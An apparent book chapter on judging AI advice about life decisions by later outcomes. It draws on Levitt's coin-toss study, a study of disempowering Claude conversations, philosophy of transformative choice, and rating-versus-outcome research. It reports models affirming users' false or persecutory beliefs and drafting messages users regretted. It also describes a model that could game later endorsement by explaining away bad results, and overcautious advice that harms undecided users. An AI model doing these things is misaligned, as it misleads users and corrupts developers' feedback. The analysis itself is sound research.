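The coin influenced people. On important decisions, those who got heads were 11.1 percentage points more likely to report a change at two months than those who got tails, and 11.2 points more likely at six months. On less important ones, the differences were 36.4 and 29.5 points. But for important decisions, people's existing intentions mattered far more than the coin. Those who had put their chance of changing at 100% were about 59 points more likely to have changed at two months than those who had put it at zero.

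Levitt used the coin as what economists call an instrument, something that shifts people's choices at random and affects their results in no other way. The calculation for important decisions at six months has three steps:

1. Compare the average happiness of people who got heads and people who got tails. Levitt's estimates imply that the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a scale from 1 to 10.
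2. Compare the share in each group who made the change. It was 11.2 points higher in the heads group.
3. Divide the first difference by the second: 0.24 / 0.112 gives about 2.15 points.

The result is the average effect of the change on people who would make it after heads but not after tails. It doesn't measure the effect on people who would have quit or stayed whichever way the coin landed. The method also assumes that people don't deliberately do the opposite of what the coin recommends.

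The table compares this estimate with the simple difference between people who made an important change and people who did not. The last three measures run from 0 (no) to 1 (yes).

| Measure | Simple difference | Effect estimated from the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness at two months | +0.78 | +0.55 (not significant) |
| Happiness at six months | +1.01 | +2.15 |
| Thinks the decision was correct, two months | +0.15 | +0.46 |
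| Would decide the same way with perfect foresight, two months | +0.03 | +0.29 |
| Better off than at the time of the toss, six months | +0.15 | +0.41 |

An earlier version of the paper, *Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2016), reports a gain in happiness of about one standard deviation at six months, which is very large for a single decision. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 3.4 points. For less important decisions, the coin toss had no clear effect on happiness at either time.

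In the same study, across all decisions at two months, people who had made a change were 0.45 points happier than those who had not, but the effect estimated from the coin toss was only 0.04 points. Most of the apparent benefit in the simple comparison evidently came from other differences between the two groups.

### Weaknesses of the coin study

Participants were far from typical, as most came through the blog, podcast and social media of *Freakonomics*, Levitt's popular economics series, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to let a coin influence a major decision. Levitt considers whether they had just been putting off obviously necessary changes, but argues that such people would have become much happier within two months. That argument is weak because the two-month estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit of 1.5 points, and the first weeks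 after a breakup may be unpleasant even when the breakup is right.

Many people also dropped out. The six-month estimate covers 2,874 of the 8,026 important tosses, or 36%, partly because the study ended before some participants were due their second survey. Levitt used the friends' reports to check who was missing. Among people whose friends described them as happier than average at six months, 82% of those who had made a change answered the survey, compared with 69% of those who had not. Among less happy people, the figures were 69% and 64%. Levitt calculates that this pattern exaggerates the simple difference in happiness by roughly 20%.

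The estimate from the coin is less vulnerable, because happy people were about equally likely to reply after heads (77%) and after tails (75%). But at six months, 75% of people who had followed the coin replied, compared with 68% of those who had not. Levitt thinks this could account for 25–30% of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions. To that extent, the respondents were no longer randomly divided, and the estimate partly reflects who chose to change.

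Happiness was self-reported, and people who have left a partner may rate themselves happier because they want to believe they were right. Levitt found little sign of this bias. Among 323 people rated by both themselves and a friend at six months, those who had made a change were happier than those who had not by 1.34 points on their own ratings and 1.41 on their friends' ratings. There were too few friends' ratings to check the estimate from the coin toss in the same way.

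The results for single decisions are weaker still. Quitting a job and breaking up were the only important decisions with significant gains in happiness at six months (5.2 and 2.7 points). The estimate for quitting is unstable because it was calculated by dividing by the coin's effect on the share who quit, which was uncertain and only 7 percentage points. Its confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 9.7 points, although nobody can rise by more than 9 on a scale from 1 to 10. The estimated effect of going back to school was almost exactly zero.

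### What the coin study implies for cautious advice

An AI model that always recommended staying put might seem safer than it is. If a model encourages someone to resign and the plan fails, the failure is visible and the user may complain, but if it talks someone out of a change that would have made them happier, neither the user nor the developer will know.

Levitt's results suggest that the second kind of loss is common among undecided people. Those who made important changes did better on average than those who didn't, although standard economic theory predicts that people who are truly torn should do about equally well either way. In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt concludes that anyone who can't decide should choose the option that involves change. A model that always advised caution would, on average, steer such people toward the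 worse choice.

The rule applies to few of the people who ask for advice. The World Economic Forum (2016) pointed out that the finding concerns only participants who let the coin decide, and the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Randomised experiment*, also limits the lesson to people who are genuinely unsure. Levitt's site warned people with firm predictions that they seemed to have made up their minds, though they could still toss the coin. The study therefore doesn't support a model encouraging a user who is already eager to resign.

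A coin flip also doesn't depend on anything about the person. An adviser who asks about savings and experience should be able to identify some of the people who would gain from quitting, and can suggest a third option, such as the weekend market stall. Levitt did not measure the happiness of the partners whom participants left. If those partners were miserable, the total benefit of the breakups was smaller than estimated.

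### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two kinds of advice (80% power), and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. If results are roughly equally spread out in both groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference in average results divided by the standard deviation of individual results. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. For *d* = 0.2, about the size of the difference in social satisfaction in the three-week trial, each group needs about 390 people. For *d* = 0.05, each group needs 6,280 people. An effect a quarter as large requires 16 times as many people because *d* is squared.

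The same method works for the bakery example, where the spread differs between the two plans. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a result with two possible values is *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of the gap between them, where *p* is the chance of success. Leaving now has a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 × 130² = 3,549, and starting part-time has 0.25 × 0.75 × 85² ≈ 1,355. The means differ by 7.25, so each group needs

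*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (3,549 + 1,355) / 7.25² ≈ 730

That figure assumes everyone follows the model's recommendation. If the recommendation changes only one choice in ten, the number needed rises roughly a hundredfold, to about 73,000 per group, provided results vary about as much as before. In Levitt's study, the coin changed roughly one important decision in nine.

Dropout further raises the number of people a trial needs. If only 36% of people answer, a trial that needs 730 results per group must start with about 2,030 people per group, and recruiting more people doesn't correct a bias in who replies. Researchers can sometimes manage with fewer people by measuring each person's change from their starting point, as Luettgau and colleagues did with well-being. That removes lasting differences between people from the comparison, but it doesn't help with an outcome that has no starting point,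 such as whether a new bakery survives.

A large trial can also produce a statistically significant but misleading result if it measures the wrong thing. If the developer counted only successful bakeries (30% against 25%), a trial with about 1,250 people in each group, all following the advice, would have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference in favour of leaving now, even though that is the worse plan.

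### When researchers cannot randomise

Developers may be unwilling to assign advice about divorce at random, and they may want to learn from past conversations. Target trial emulation is a more careful way to learn from them than simply comparing groups. Researchers first describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run, including who could take part, which courses of action it would compare, when follow-up would begin, and how they would measure and analyse the outcome. They then apply those rules as closely as they can to existing records and adjust for differences between the groups that randomisation would have evened out.

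*The risk associated with ultra-processed food intake on depressive symptoms* applies this procedure to records of people over 70. The imagined trial would assign them to a high or low intake of ultra-processed food, while the emulation compared people who already ate at least four servings a day with people who ate fewer. The researchers repeated the analysis without people who had marked depressive symptoms or took antidepressants at the start, since low mood might have influenced their diet.

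In an emulation, researchers assign people to groups using information available on the first day, which prevents a common mistake. Suppose a developer follows users for six months after they ask about resigning, then sorts them by whether they resigned or stayed. Anyone whose employer dismissed them in the second month, before they could resign, would count as having stayed, which would make staying look worse than it was.

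Perlis, Gunning and colleagues applied the method to AI use in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026). They used three rounds of a survey of American adults between June 2024 and January 2025. Of 19,099 people at the start, 15.0% used generative AI at least several times a week. At follow-up, these frequent users' scores on a 0-to-27 depression questionnaire had changed by 0.18 points less than other people's (95% confidence interval 0.94 less to 0.59 more). The result is not evidence that frequent use causes or relieves depression.

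The same team had found a link when it questioned people only once. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily AI users scored 1.08 points higher for depression than people who never used it, after adjustment for characteristics such as age and income. The researchers noted that depression might equally be leading people to use AI. They later said that such findings may have come from differences between users and non-users, as quoted in HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the emulation grouped people who used AI several times a week with daily users, which could hide an effect of daily use.

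The emulation's main weakness is that only 3,109 people (16.3%) returned for follow-up. If frequent users came back at the same rate as others, the result depends on about 470 of them. Adjustment can correct for characteristics the survey recorded, but not for unrecorded reasons for dropping out, such as becoming too depressed to answer questionnaires. The study also covered every use of AI, including work and school, so it provides little evidence about personal advice.

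An emulation of advice could use more complete records than most studies of this kind. A doctor's recommendation may depend on how ill a patient looks, which the records leave out. A model's first reply depends only on the user's message, the model's standing instructions and any stored information about the user, all of which the developer could keep. Models also usually pick their words partly at random, so two people who write nearly the same message can get different recommendations by chance. A developer could compare such people to estimate the effect of getting one recommendation instead of the other.

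The effect of later replies is harder to estimate, because those replies depend on how the user responds. Someone determined to resign may push back until the model agrees, and the same determination may affect how their new business fares. The effect of following the advice is even harder to estimate, because a user's decision to follow it may depend on things the user never mentions, such as a spouse's salary.

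## Whether users' later judgement is more than delayed approval

Even in a well-run trial, the easiest outcome to measure for most personal decisions is what the user now thinks of the advice. Later endorsement is the user's judgement, once the results are known, that the advice was good. It comes from the same person as the first thumbs-up, sometimes through the same button, so a sceptic could call it the same approval collected later.

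The main reason to think users' later judgement is more than delayed approval is that they then have information the adviser could not invent. A model can earn a high first rating for a bakery plan by describing queues of customers, but the description doesn't bring customers in. A year later, the baker knows the weekly takings, the working hours and how the partner has coped. A rating made then favours forecasts that came true over those that only sounded good. For this reason, some researchers have begun to train models on ratings made in hindsight.

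However, the baker must also decide why the year went as it did and how much each part of it matters, and the advice may have influenced both judgements. If a model has convinced a man that his brother is plotting against him, he will probably take his brother's silence as proof. A woman who had a child after a model encouraged her to will judge that encouragement as a mother.

### Disempowering conversations and their ratings

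*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and two academic groups, is the largest study to compare ratings before and after users seem to have acted. It covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. In the study, a person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly looked for disempowerment potential, meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects.

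| Kind of potential | What happens in the conversation | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The model supports false or doubtful beliefs | Claude gives the user wrong ideas about which other jobs would suit them | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves judgements of right, wrong or worth to the model | The user starts to put pay or titles above the creative work they really care about | 1 in 2,100 |
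| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values | The user sends a cover letter, exactly as Claude drafted it, that hides their real motives | 1 in 6,000 |

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model graded the rest from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the stronger model's grades were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a grader that always answered "mild" would fail it only on severe cases.

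Moderate or severe potential appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. The model distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with what users already suspected, and seldom by inventing facts. These beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling. Users usually asked for the judgements and scripts they received, and rarely objected to them.

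Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up for each kind of distortion with the share for all rated conversations. They did this for conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and again for those with signs that the distortion had occurred. Such signs included a user saying they had sent a message and regretted it, or had acted on a false belief.

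| What was distorted | Thumbs-up rate where there was potential | Thumbs-up rate where there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The higher ratings for potentially disempowering conversations fit the earlier evidence that people like affirmation, but some of these users may simply have wanted a clear answer. The researchers also had a preference model score pairs of replies to invented conversations. In one conversation, a parent's three-year-old was screaming because the television had gone off. Both replies told the parent to keep the limit, but one gave firm instructions and the other added that the parent knew the child best. The model gave the firm reply 1.25 and the other 0.56, although the researchers' grader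 counted the firm reply as disempowering. A parent dealing with a screaming child could reasonably prefer the firm reply too. Across 360 such conversations, choosing replies by the model's scores did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

The lower ratings for distorted actions are an encouraging sign for learning from later endorsement. Some users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then came back to say that it did not sound like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. Since Claude drafted it, they had learned something from the other person's reaction and from seeing the message as their own act.

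The exception matters more for the design of outcome tracking. People who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still gave high ratings, even when the consequences included lost money, damaged relationships and legal trouble. Most indicated that they still held the beliefs and had no regrets. Someone who thinks that colleagues are conspiring against them may confront the colleagues, meet with anger, and take the anger as confirmation. Waiting longer would not correct such a rating, because the person would interpret each new event in light of the same false belief.

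### How much a transcript reveals about later events

The fall in ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used regret as one of the signs of distorted actions and value judgements. A user who writes "I regretted it instantly" will tend to give the conversation a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues give this as part of their explanation for the low ratings. For beliefs, the selection could raise ratings instead, because the signs that a user had adopted a belief included remarks close to praise, such as "you've opened my eyes".

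The study also compares one group of conversations with another rather than following the same people over time, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so the comparison can't show that a particular user approved at first and changed their mind later. The researchers could see only single conversations, so a user who sent the message, lost a friend and never mentioned it to Claude would count only as a case of potential distortion.

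Suppose 1,000 people send messages that a model wrote for them, and 300 come to regret it. If one in ten of those 300 returns to the same conversation to say so, researchers will find 30 cases of regret, nearly all with bad ratings. They will have no later judgement from the other 270, or from most of the 700 who were content. The 30 cases show that some people change their minds after acting, but researchers can learn almost nothing from them about how often this happens.

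In the December sample, about 720 conversations (0.048%) showed signs of actual reality distortion and about 270 (0.018%) showed signs of actual action distortion. The researchers found no cases of actual value judgement distortion. They regard all these figures as likely underestimates, partly because people can act against their values for years without noticing. They also warn that people who click the rating buttons may differ from other users. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, but the researchers could not tell whether the model, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

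### How people look back on their own choices

People can misjudge a past choice even if nobody has misled them, partly because they tend to justify what they have already chosen. Brehm (1956), in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, had women students rate eight products, such as a toaster and a desk lamp. Each student then chose one of two products to keep and rated all eight again. The students tended to rate the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower, especially if they had first rated the two similarly. Students who received a product without choosing it did not show this pattern.

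Part of the effect may be an illusion. Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that a first rating measures preference imprecisely and that the choice gives more evidence of what the person already liked. A second rating could therefore move towards the choice even if no preference had changed. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, pooled experiments that avoided this problem and still found an effect.

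People have far more to justify after leaving a job than after getting a new toaster. The need to justify a choice may be one reason why people in the UK trial who had followed a chatbot's advice rated it more highly than people who had not, even if the advice was only about a hobby. Large decisions don't always produce this bias, though. The friends' reports in Levitt's coin-toss study showed little sign of it.

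People also underestimate how well they will adapt to disappointment. In one study in *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being denied tenure, a permanent post. They expected denial to make them considerably less happy for several years. But former assistant professors who had been denied tenure in recent years were not significantly less happy than those who had received it. The predictions and the results came from different people, so the comparison is not exact.

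People adapt to their circumstances, which makes it hard for them to picture the life they did not choose. A woman who resigned may credit the advice with saving her from a miserable year, though she would probably have got used to much of what she disliked if she had stayed. Adaptation can also hide a real loss after a bad result. Someone who gave up a career and is now content but short of money may see no fault in the advice, although a better plan could have left them just as content and able to pay their bills.

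Hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known result as more predictable than it was, affects how people judge the adviser's foresight. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave participants a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. Participants who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Participants who had read that the Gurkhas won also gave that outcome a higher chance than those who did not know the result. In a further experiment, telling people to answer as if they did not know the result did not remove the effect.

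Hindsight bias may lead a user whose bakery has failed to feel that the model should have predicted the failure, even if it gave accurate odds. This bias is separate from outcome bias, but the two probably reinforce each other. A developer who trained on such complaints could produce a model that warns against everything.

Self-justification and hindsight bias do not reliably cancel out. Users who see the decision as their own have a reason to defend it and the advice behind it, while users who feel that the model pushed them can blame the model, as did the Claude users who complained that it had made them do stupid things. After the same bad result, users could therefore rate a directive model lower than a model that gave the same recommendation and then told them that the decision was theirs.

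### Choices that create the person who approves of them

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a problem with relying on later judgement that would remain even if people remembered perfectly and reasoned well. She first imagines choosing between working on a paper and going to the cinema. She concludes that she should work because she will be glad of it tomorrow, which seems sensible. Then she imagines a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a baby now. The girl knows that she would love the child and would never wish it away. By the same reasoning, she should conceive now, although waiting would be much better for her.

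The girl would not be irrational or mistaken to be glad later. As a mother, she could admit that waiting would have made her life easier and still reasonably prefer the life with this particular child in it. But at fourteen she does not yet love any such child, so the preference is not reasonable for her then. Harman concludes that a preference can be reasonable after a choice without having been a good reason to make it.

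Harman rejects the principle that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and will be in no worse a position to judge then, you should adopt that preference now. This principle would make later endorsement authoritative. A similar principle about beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs are always supposed to be true and the truth about a past event doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to want does change, because it depends partly on whom we love and who we have become.

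The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would love the child she had later. Harman thinks this observation leaves something out. If being glad either way made both choices reasonable, having a baby at fourteen would be reasonable, and it isn't. We also can't just pick the choice that would bring the stronger gladness. Harman describes a mother of four who is only just managing and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would find the thought of its not existing unbearable, whereas if she didn't, she would be mildly satisfied with her prudence. On a five-point survey, she would therefore rate the worse choice higher.

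Harman still thinks that expecting to be glad of a choice is usually good evidence for it, because people tend to be glad of a choice when it made things better. The evidence fails if the gladness would be unreasonable, or would come from misleading information, from love for someone, or from no longer being able to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Misleading information explains the gladness of the Claude users who stayed grateful for their false beliefs. The conditions about love and identity apply to much of the advice with the largest consequences, about children, marriage, emigration or faith, but hardly at all to advice about a dispute over a deposit.

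L. A. Paul, another philosopher, calls the experiences behind such changes transformative. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes definitions from Paul's book, by which some of these experiences teach a person what they could not have learned any other way, and some revise their core preferences or their sense of who they are. In the talk *The Transformative Experience* (Paul, 2014), Paul imagines a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and say it is fabulous, but they also say you can't understand what it is like until you are one.

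Paul's more realistic case is a person who has no children and doesn't want any. Suppose all the research shows that people like this become much happier as parents and come to prefer parenthood. If the person follows the research, they set aside everything they care about now in favour of what they would care about after becoming a parent. An AI developer with thousands of glowing reports from users who had children would be in the position of the vampire's friends. The reports could all be sincere, but they would come only from people whom the choice had changed.

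### Replies to Paul and other ways to test approval

Several philosophers think that Paul exaggerates how little we can know in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes two main replies. The first is that caring for a much younger sibling, or watching a friend become a parent, may teach someone a good deal about parenthood. The second is that imagination can build on experiences such as babysitting, though some people do this better than others. *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (Harman, 2015) argues that a woman could in any case rely on what mothers tell her. Harman then considers the objection that this testimony may be unreliable because parents are thinking of how glad they are that their children exist.

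The encyclopedia also gives an example from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all mothers describe childbirth as miraculous, but only 10% of those who refuse an epidural do. A woman who plans to refuse one can't take 50% as her own chance. Likewise, reports from earlier users help a new user only if the model can identify the ones who resemble her. But even an exact forecast of how she will feel wouldn't settle whether to go by her present or her future values.

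Economists and lawyers face this question when they judge nudges, ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any option. A common test is whether the people steered are better off by their own judgement. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) finds the test most useful where people already have clear preferences or need help with self-control. The test gives less guidance if people would be content with either option, or if the nudge itself produces the later preference. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) concludes that the test may have no unique answer for life-changing choices, since people might be happy either way.

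The economist Robert Sugden disputes part of this account. Collins's *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* quotes Sugden's discussion of a patient who will be happy with his decision whether his doctor steers him towards an operation or away from it. Sugden thinks it is wrong to say that the steering changes the patient's preferences. A doctor may just be drawing attention to the benefits of the operation. A model can do the same by dwelling on either the freedom of self-employment or the security of a salary.

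Asking people both before and after, and accepting a choice only if they favour it both times, is an improvement, but Pettigrew (2023) shows in *Nudging for changing selves* that it can also fail. Imagine someone who wants to adopt a child and values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. After adopting, they value their life as a parent at only 12, but a childless life at 8. They prefer parenthood both times, so the choice passes the test, yet they value their life far less than they would have if they had stayed childless. Asking "Are you glad you did it?" would miss this fall, but asking them before and after how good their life is would reveal it.

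Pettigrew proposes averaging the values of a person's present and future selves. Suppose the present self counts for three-quarters and the future self for one-quarter. If someone values parenthood at 128 now but would value it at 12 after adopting, then adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, which is less than the 120 for staying childless. Another person values parenthood at 8 and a childless life at 12, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting. For them, adopting scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, which is more than the 12 for staying childless.

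This gives a sensible answer for the unhappy parent, but it does not fully solve Paul's problem. In the second case, adopting is the better choice whenever the future self's weight is more than one-thirtieth, so a large enough change in preferences can outweigh nearly any present reluctance. Pettigrew accepts that people may set the weights differently, within limits. A developer would have to learn each user's weights, and many users have never thought about them.

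Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, considers choices people make for others, mainly parents for their children. He describes an old circus clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Howard is suspicious of such approval because the injury took away most of the clown's other options, and people often come to prefer what is left to them. He also argues that nobody should rely on the approval that follows one choice without asking what attitudes the alternatives would have produced.

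A developer can make that comparison better than a single user can. Suppose that a year later, 85% of the people a model advised to resign are glad, and so are 85% of similar people it advised to stay. Their gladness then gives no reason to prefer either recommendation, though the first figure alone would have made the advice to resign look excellent. A difference between the groups would be more informative, but Harman's mother of four shows that the option people are gladder about may still be the worse one.

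Howard also distinguishes accepting a result from endorsing the decision that led to it. If a parent gambles a child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it, the child may be happy to have the money and still think the gamble was indefensible. Users can draw the same distinction about advice if someone asks them about the decision and the result separately.

### An adviser who helps to interpret the result

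Many users go back to the model and tell it what happened, so they don't reach their later judgement alone. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe, users asked what to write to a romantic interest, sent it, and returned for the next instruction, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more. In others, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as evidence that someone was persecuting the user.

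Suppose a model advises a woman to write her sister a frank letter, and the sister does not answer. The sister may be hurt, busy or unsure what to say. If the model tells the woman that the silence proves her sister can't respect boundaries, the letter begins to look like a success. The woman will then sincerely endorse the advice, but partly because the model that gave it also interpreted the result for her.

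Rewarding later endorsement could favour explaining away bad results over giving better advice. Suppose half of a model's advice turns out well, and users endorse 90% of the advice that does and 30% of the advice that doesn't. Overall endorsement is 60%. If the model improves its advice until 55% of it turns out well, endorsement rises to 63%. If it gives the same advice but learns to explain bad results so that users endorse 50% of the advice that turns out badly, endorsement rises to 70%. The second change earns more reward even though it doesn't help users make better decisions.

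A developer can't simply forbid such explanations, because they are often true. A reasonable decision can turn out badly through bad luck, and a user who blames herself may need to hear that. The developer could instead ask for her judgement before the model discusses the result with her.

### Making later judgements more informative

One remedy is for users to write down what would count as success before they act. The baker might write that after a year the market stall should cover its costs and the partner should be willing to carry on, and note the 25% chance of success. The written odds make it harder to believe later that failure was obvious from the start, and the written goals make it harder to lower the standard without noticing. Users should ideally do this before the model recommends anything, since the advice may change what they think is important. They should also choose the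 goals themselves, because a model trained to earn good reports could suggest easy ones.

Judging advice only by goals that users set beforehand can be unfair to users whose priorities later change. Suppose 100 people resign and 50 of them meet the goals they wrote down. A year later, 45 of those 50 are glad they resigned, and so are 30 of the 50 who missed their goals. Endorsement is then 75%, while success by the written goals is 50%. Some of the 30 may be making excuses, while others have discovered that they care less about income than they thought. The developer can ask the 30 what changed and keep both figures.

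Questions about facts leave less room for justification than questions about satisfaction. "Have you spoken to your sister since the letter?" is harder to answer with a flattering story than "Was the letter a good idea?" Factual questions also help with the unhappy parent, who might say that adopting was right but report sleeping four hours a night and seeing no friends. They help much less if the user has a distorted view of events. Someone who believes that colleagues are spying on them will report the spying as a fact, so the most useful questions are about events that other people would describe the same way, such as whether the user still has the job. Facts can't settle how much a lost friendship or a free evening is worth to the user.

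It also matters who asks, because a user may not want to disappoint a chatbot that has been kind to them for months, and the chatbot may ask leading questions. An interviewer who doesn't know what the model recommended can't steer the answers towards defending that advice. The interviewer could be a person or a separate AI model, though a copy of the adviser might share its biases. But an interviewer brought in at the end can't undo the influence of months of earlier conversation. Some people would also tell a stranger less, particularly about an affair or a debt.

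People close to the user can report harms that the user overlooks or never sees. The baker's partner knows what it was like to pay the mortgage alone, and a sister knows why she did not answer the letter. They have less need to defend the user's decision, but they are not neutral. A man whose wife left him will rarely call the advice to leave good, even if it was, and a loyal friend may know only the user's version. They must also agree to take part, and asking them could reveal that the user had sought advice about them, which might be dangerous if the user has left a violent partner. In the worst cases of distorted belief, fewer people may be left to ask, since some of the Claude users had already ended relationships because of their beliefs.

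## Results that can be recorded without asking the user

Some results of advice appear in records, such as payslips, blood tests and divorce certificates, that don't depend on what the user thinks of the advice. A developer with access to such records could use them to compare two versions of a model. Users would normally have to agree to share the records, and would sometimes have to supply the figures themselves, but they would be reporting events rather than judging the advice. The table gives examples with rough timings.

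| Subject | Early results | Later results | What these leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Seeing a doctor (days), blood pressure or weight (weeks to months) | Heart attacks, disability, death (years) | Pain, worry, pleasures given up |
| Career | Interviews and offers (weeks to months) | Earnings, staying in the job, business survival (a year or more) | Interest in the work, stress, time with family |
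| Relationships | Speaking again, moving out (days to months) | Divorce, custody arrangements, court orders (months to years) | Affection, fear, whether parting was right |

Someone still has to decide which results count as good, since people value the same result differently.

### Doctors and teachers with high ratings

Doctors and teachers were receiving ratings long before chatbots existed, and researchers have compared those ratings with what happened to patients and students.

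*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national American survey of 51,946 adults who had recently seen a doctor. Patients said how often their doctors had listened carefully, explained things clearly, shown respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The most satisfied quarter had 12% higher odds of a hospital admission in the following year than the least satisfied quarter, and their care cost 8.8% more. The researchers traced deaths among 36,428 of the patients over an average of 3.9 years. After they adjusted for age, income, illness, earlier use of care and other characteristics, the death rate was 26% higher among the most satisfied patients than among the least satisfied (95% confidence interval 5% to 53%).

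Patients often ask for scans or drugs that will do them little good, and doctors often agree, which pleases the patients but exposes them to side effects. Fenton and colleagues suggest that such care might explain the extra deaths. If so, patients were giving doctors higher ratings for overtreatment. But the researchers did not observe which care was unnecessary, and they did not randomly assign patients to more or less accommodating doctors. Very ill people may also depend more on their doctors and so rate them higher. To check this, the researchers excluded patients in poor health with three or more chronic diseases, and the gap in death rates widened to 44%.

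One critic, the physician Brenda Sirovich, quoted in the forum post *I can or can not get no satisfaction*, pointed out that the difference in deaths was far larger than the differences in more immediate results such as hospital admissions. If extra treatment caused the deaths, one would expect a larger difference in treatment. The PCC, an American primary care organisation, notes that other critics cited studies in which satisfied patients did better, including lower death rates in hospital. In slides from UCLA, Hays defends surveys more narrowly, arguing that patients are the best source of information on communication and access to care, and that their answers complement measures of technical quality. The study still shows that a developer can't assume that the advisers with the happiest clients get the best results, though it doesn't show that pleasing patients causes their deaths.

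Teaching provides better evidence, because the United States Air Force Academy assigned students to professors at random in compulsory courses. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied 10,534 of its students. All sections of a course used the same syllabus and exams, and each mathematics professor marked one exam question for every student. Students then had to take later courses that built on the first, even if they had learned little from it.

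Carrell and West scored each calculus professor on how well their students did in calculus and on how well the same students did in later courses such as engineering. They ranked the professors on both scores and on students' ratings of how effectively each professor had helped them learn. Ratings tended to rise with results in calculus (a correlation of 0.36) and fall with results in later courses (−0.31). The professor whose students did worst in later courses had the sixth-best ratings.

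Exam results in the first course were also misleading, even though they didn't depend on what students thought of their professor. The professor who ranked last for students' results in later courses ranked seventh for results in the first course, and the rank correlation between the two scores was −0.68. That figure probably overstates the conflict, since the study's estimates of the underlying effects imply a correlation of about −0.15, which was not statistically significant. Even a correlation of zero would mean that the first exam did not indicate how well a professor had prepared students for later courses.

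Students of less experienced professors did better in the first course but worse in later ones than students of more experienced professors. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have taught more closely to the exam, which all professors saw in advance, but they could not test this. A professor one standard deviation above average raised students' marks by only about 5% of a standard deviation, in the current course or in later ones.

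### Health results

Some health advice produces results within weeks. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a review of trials, describes a trial of 32 adults with type 2 diabetes who needed to start or adjust insulin. Patients reached the right dose in 15 days with a conversational AI system, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care from a clinician. A developer could learn quickly from results like these, because a patient's blood sugar responds to each dose and everyone agrees on the target.

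Changes in diet and exercise take longer. In *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025) randomly referred 368 overweight adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the diabetic range) to an automated app or to human coaches. The app sent personal prompts about exercise, weight and diet. After 12 months, 31.7% of the app group and 31.9% of the coached group had met a combined target based on weight, physical activity and HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months.

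Research staff weighed participants and tested their blood, and wrist monitors recorded their activity, so nobody had to ask participants whether the coaching had worked. But both groups were coached, so the trial can't show how many people would have met the target without coaching. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the app as no worse than human coaching if its success rate was less than 15 percentage points lower, which is a generous margin when only about 32% of the group with human coaches met the target.

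*User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention* (Lalani, Siew and colleagues, 2026) is a later analysis of 151 people from the app group. The odds of success for the third who opened the app on the most days were 2.59 times those for the third who opened it on the fewest. But the keenest users, like people who choose to follow advice, may have been more likely to succeed anyway.

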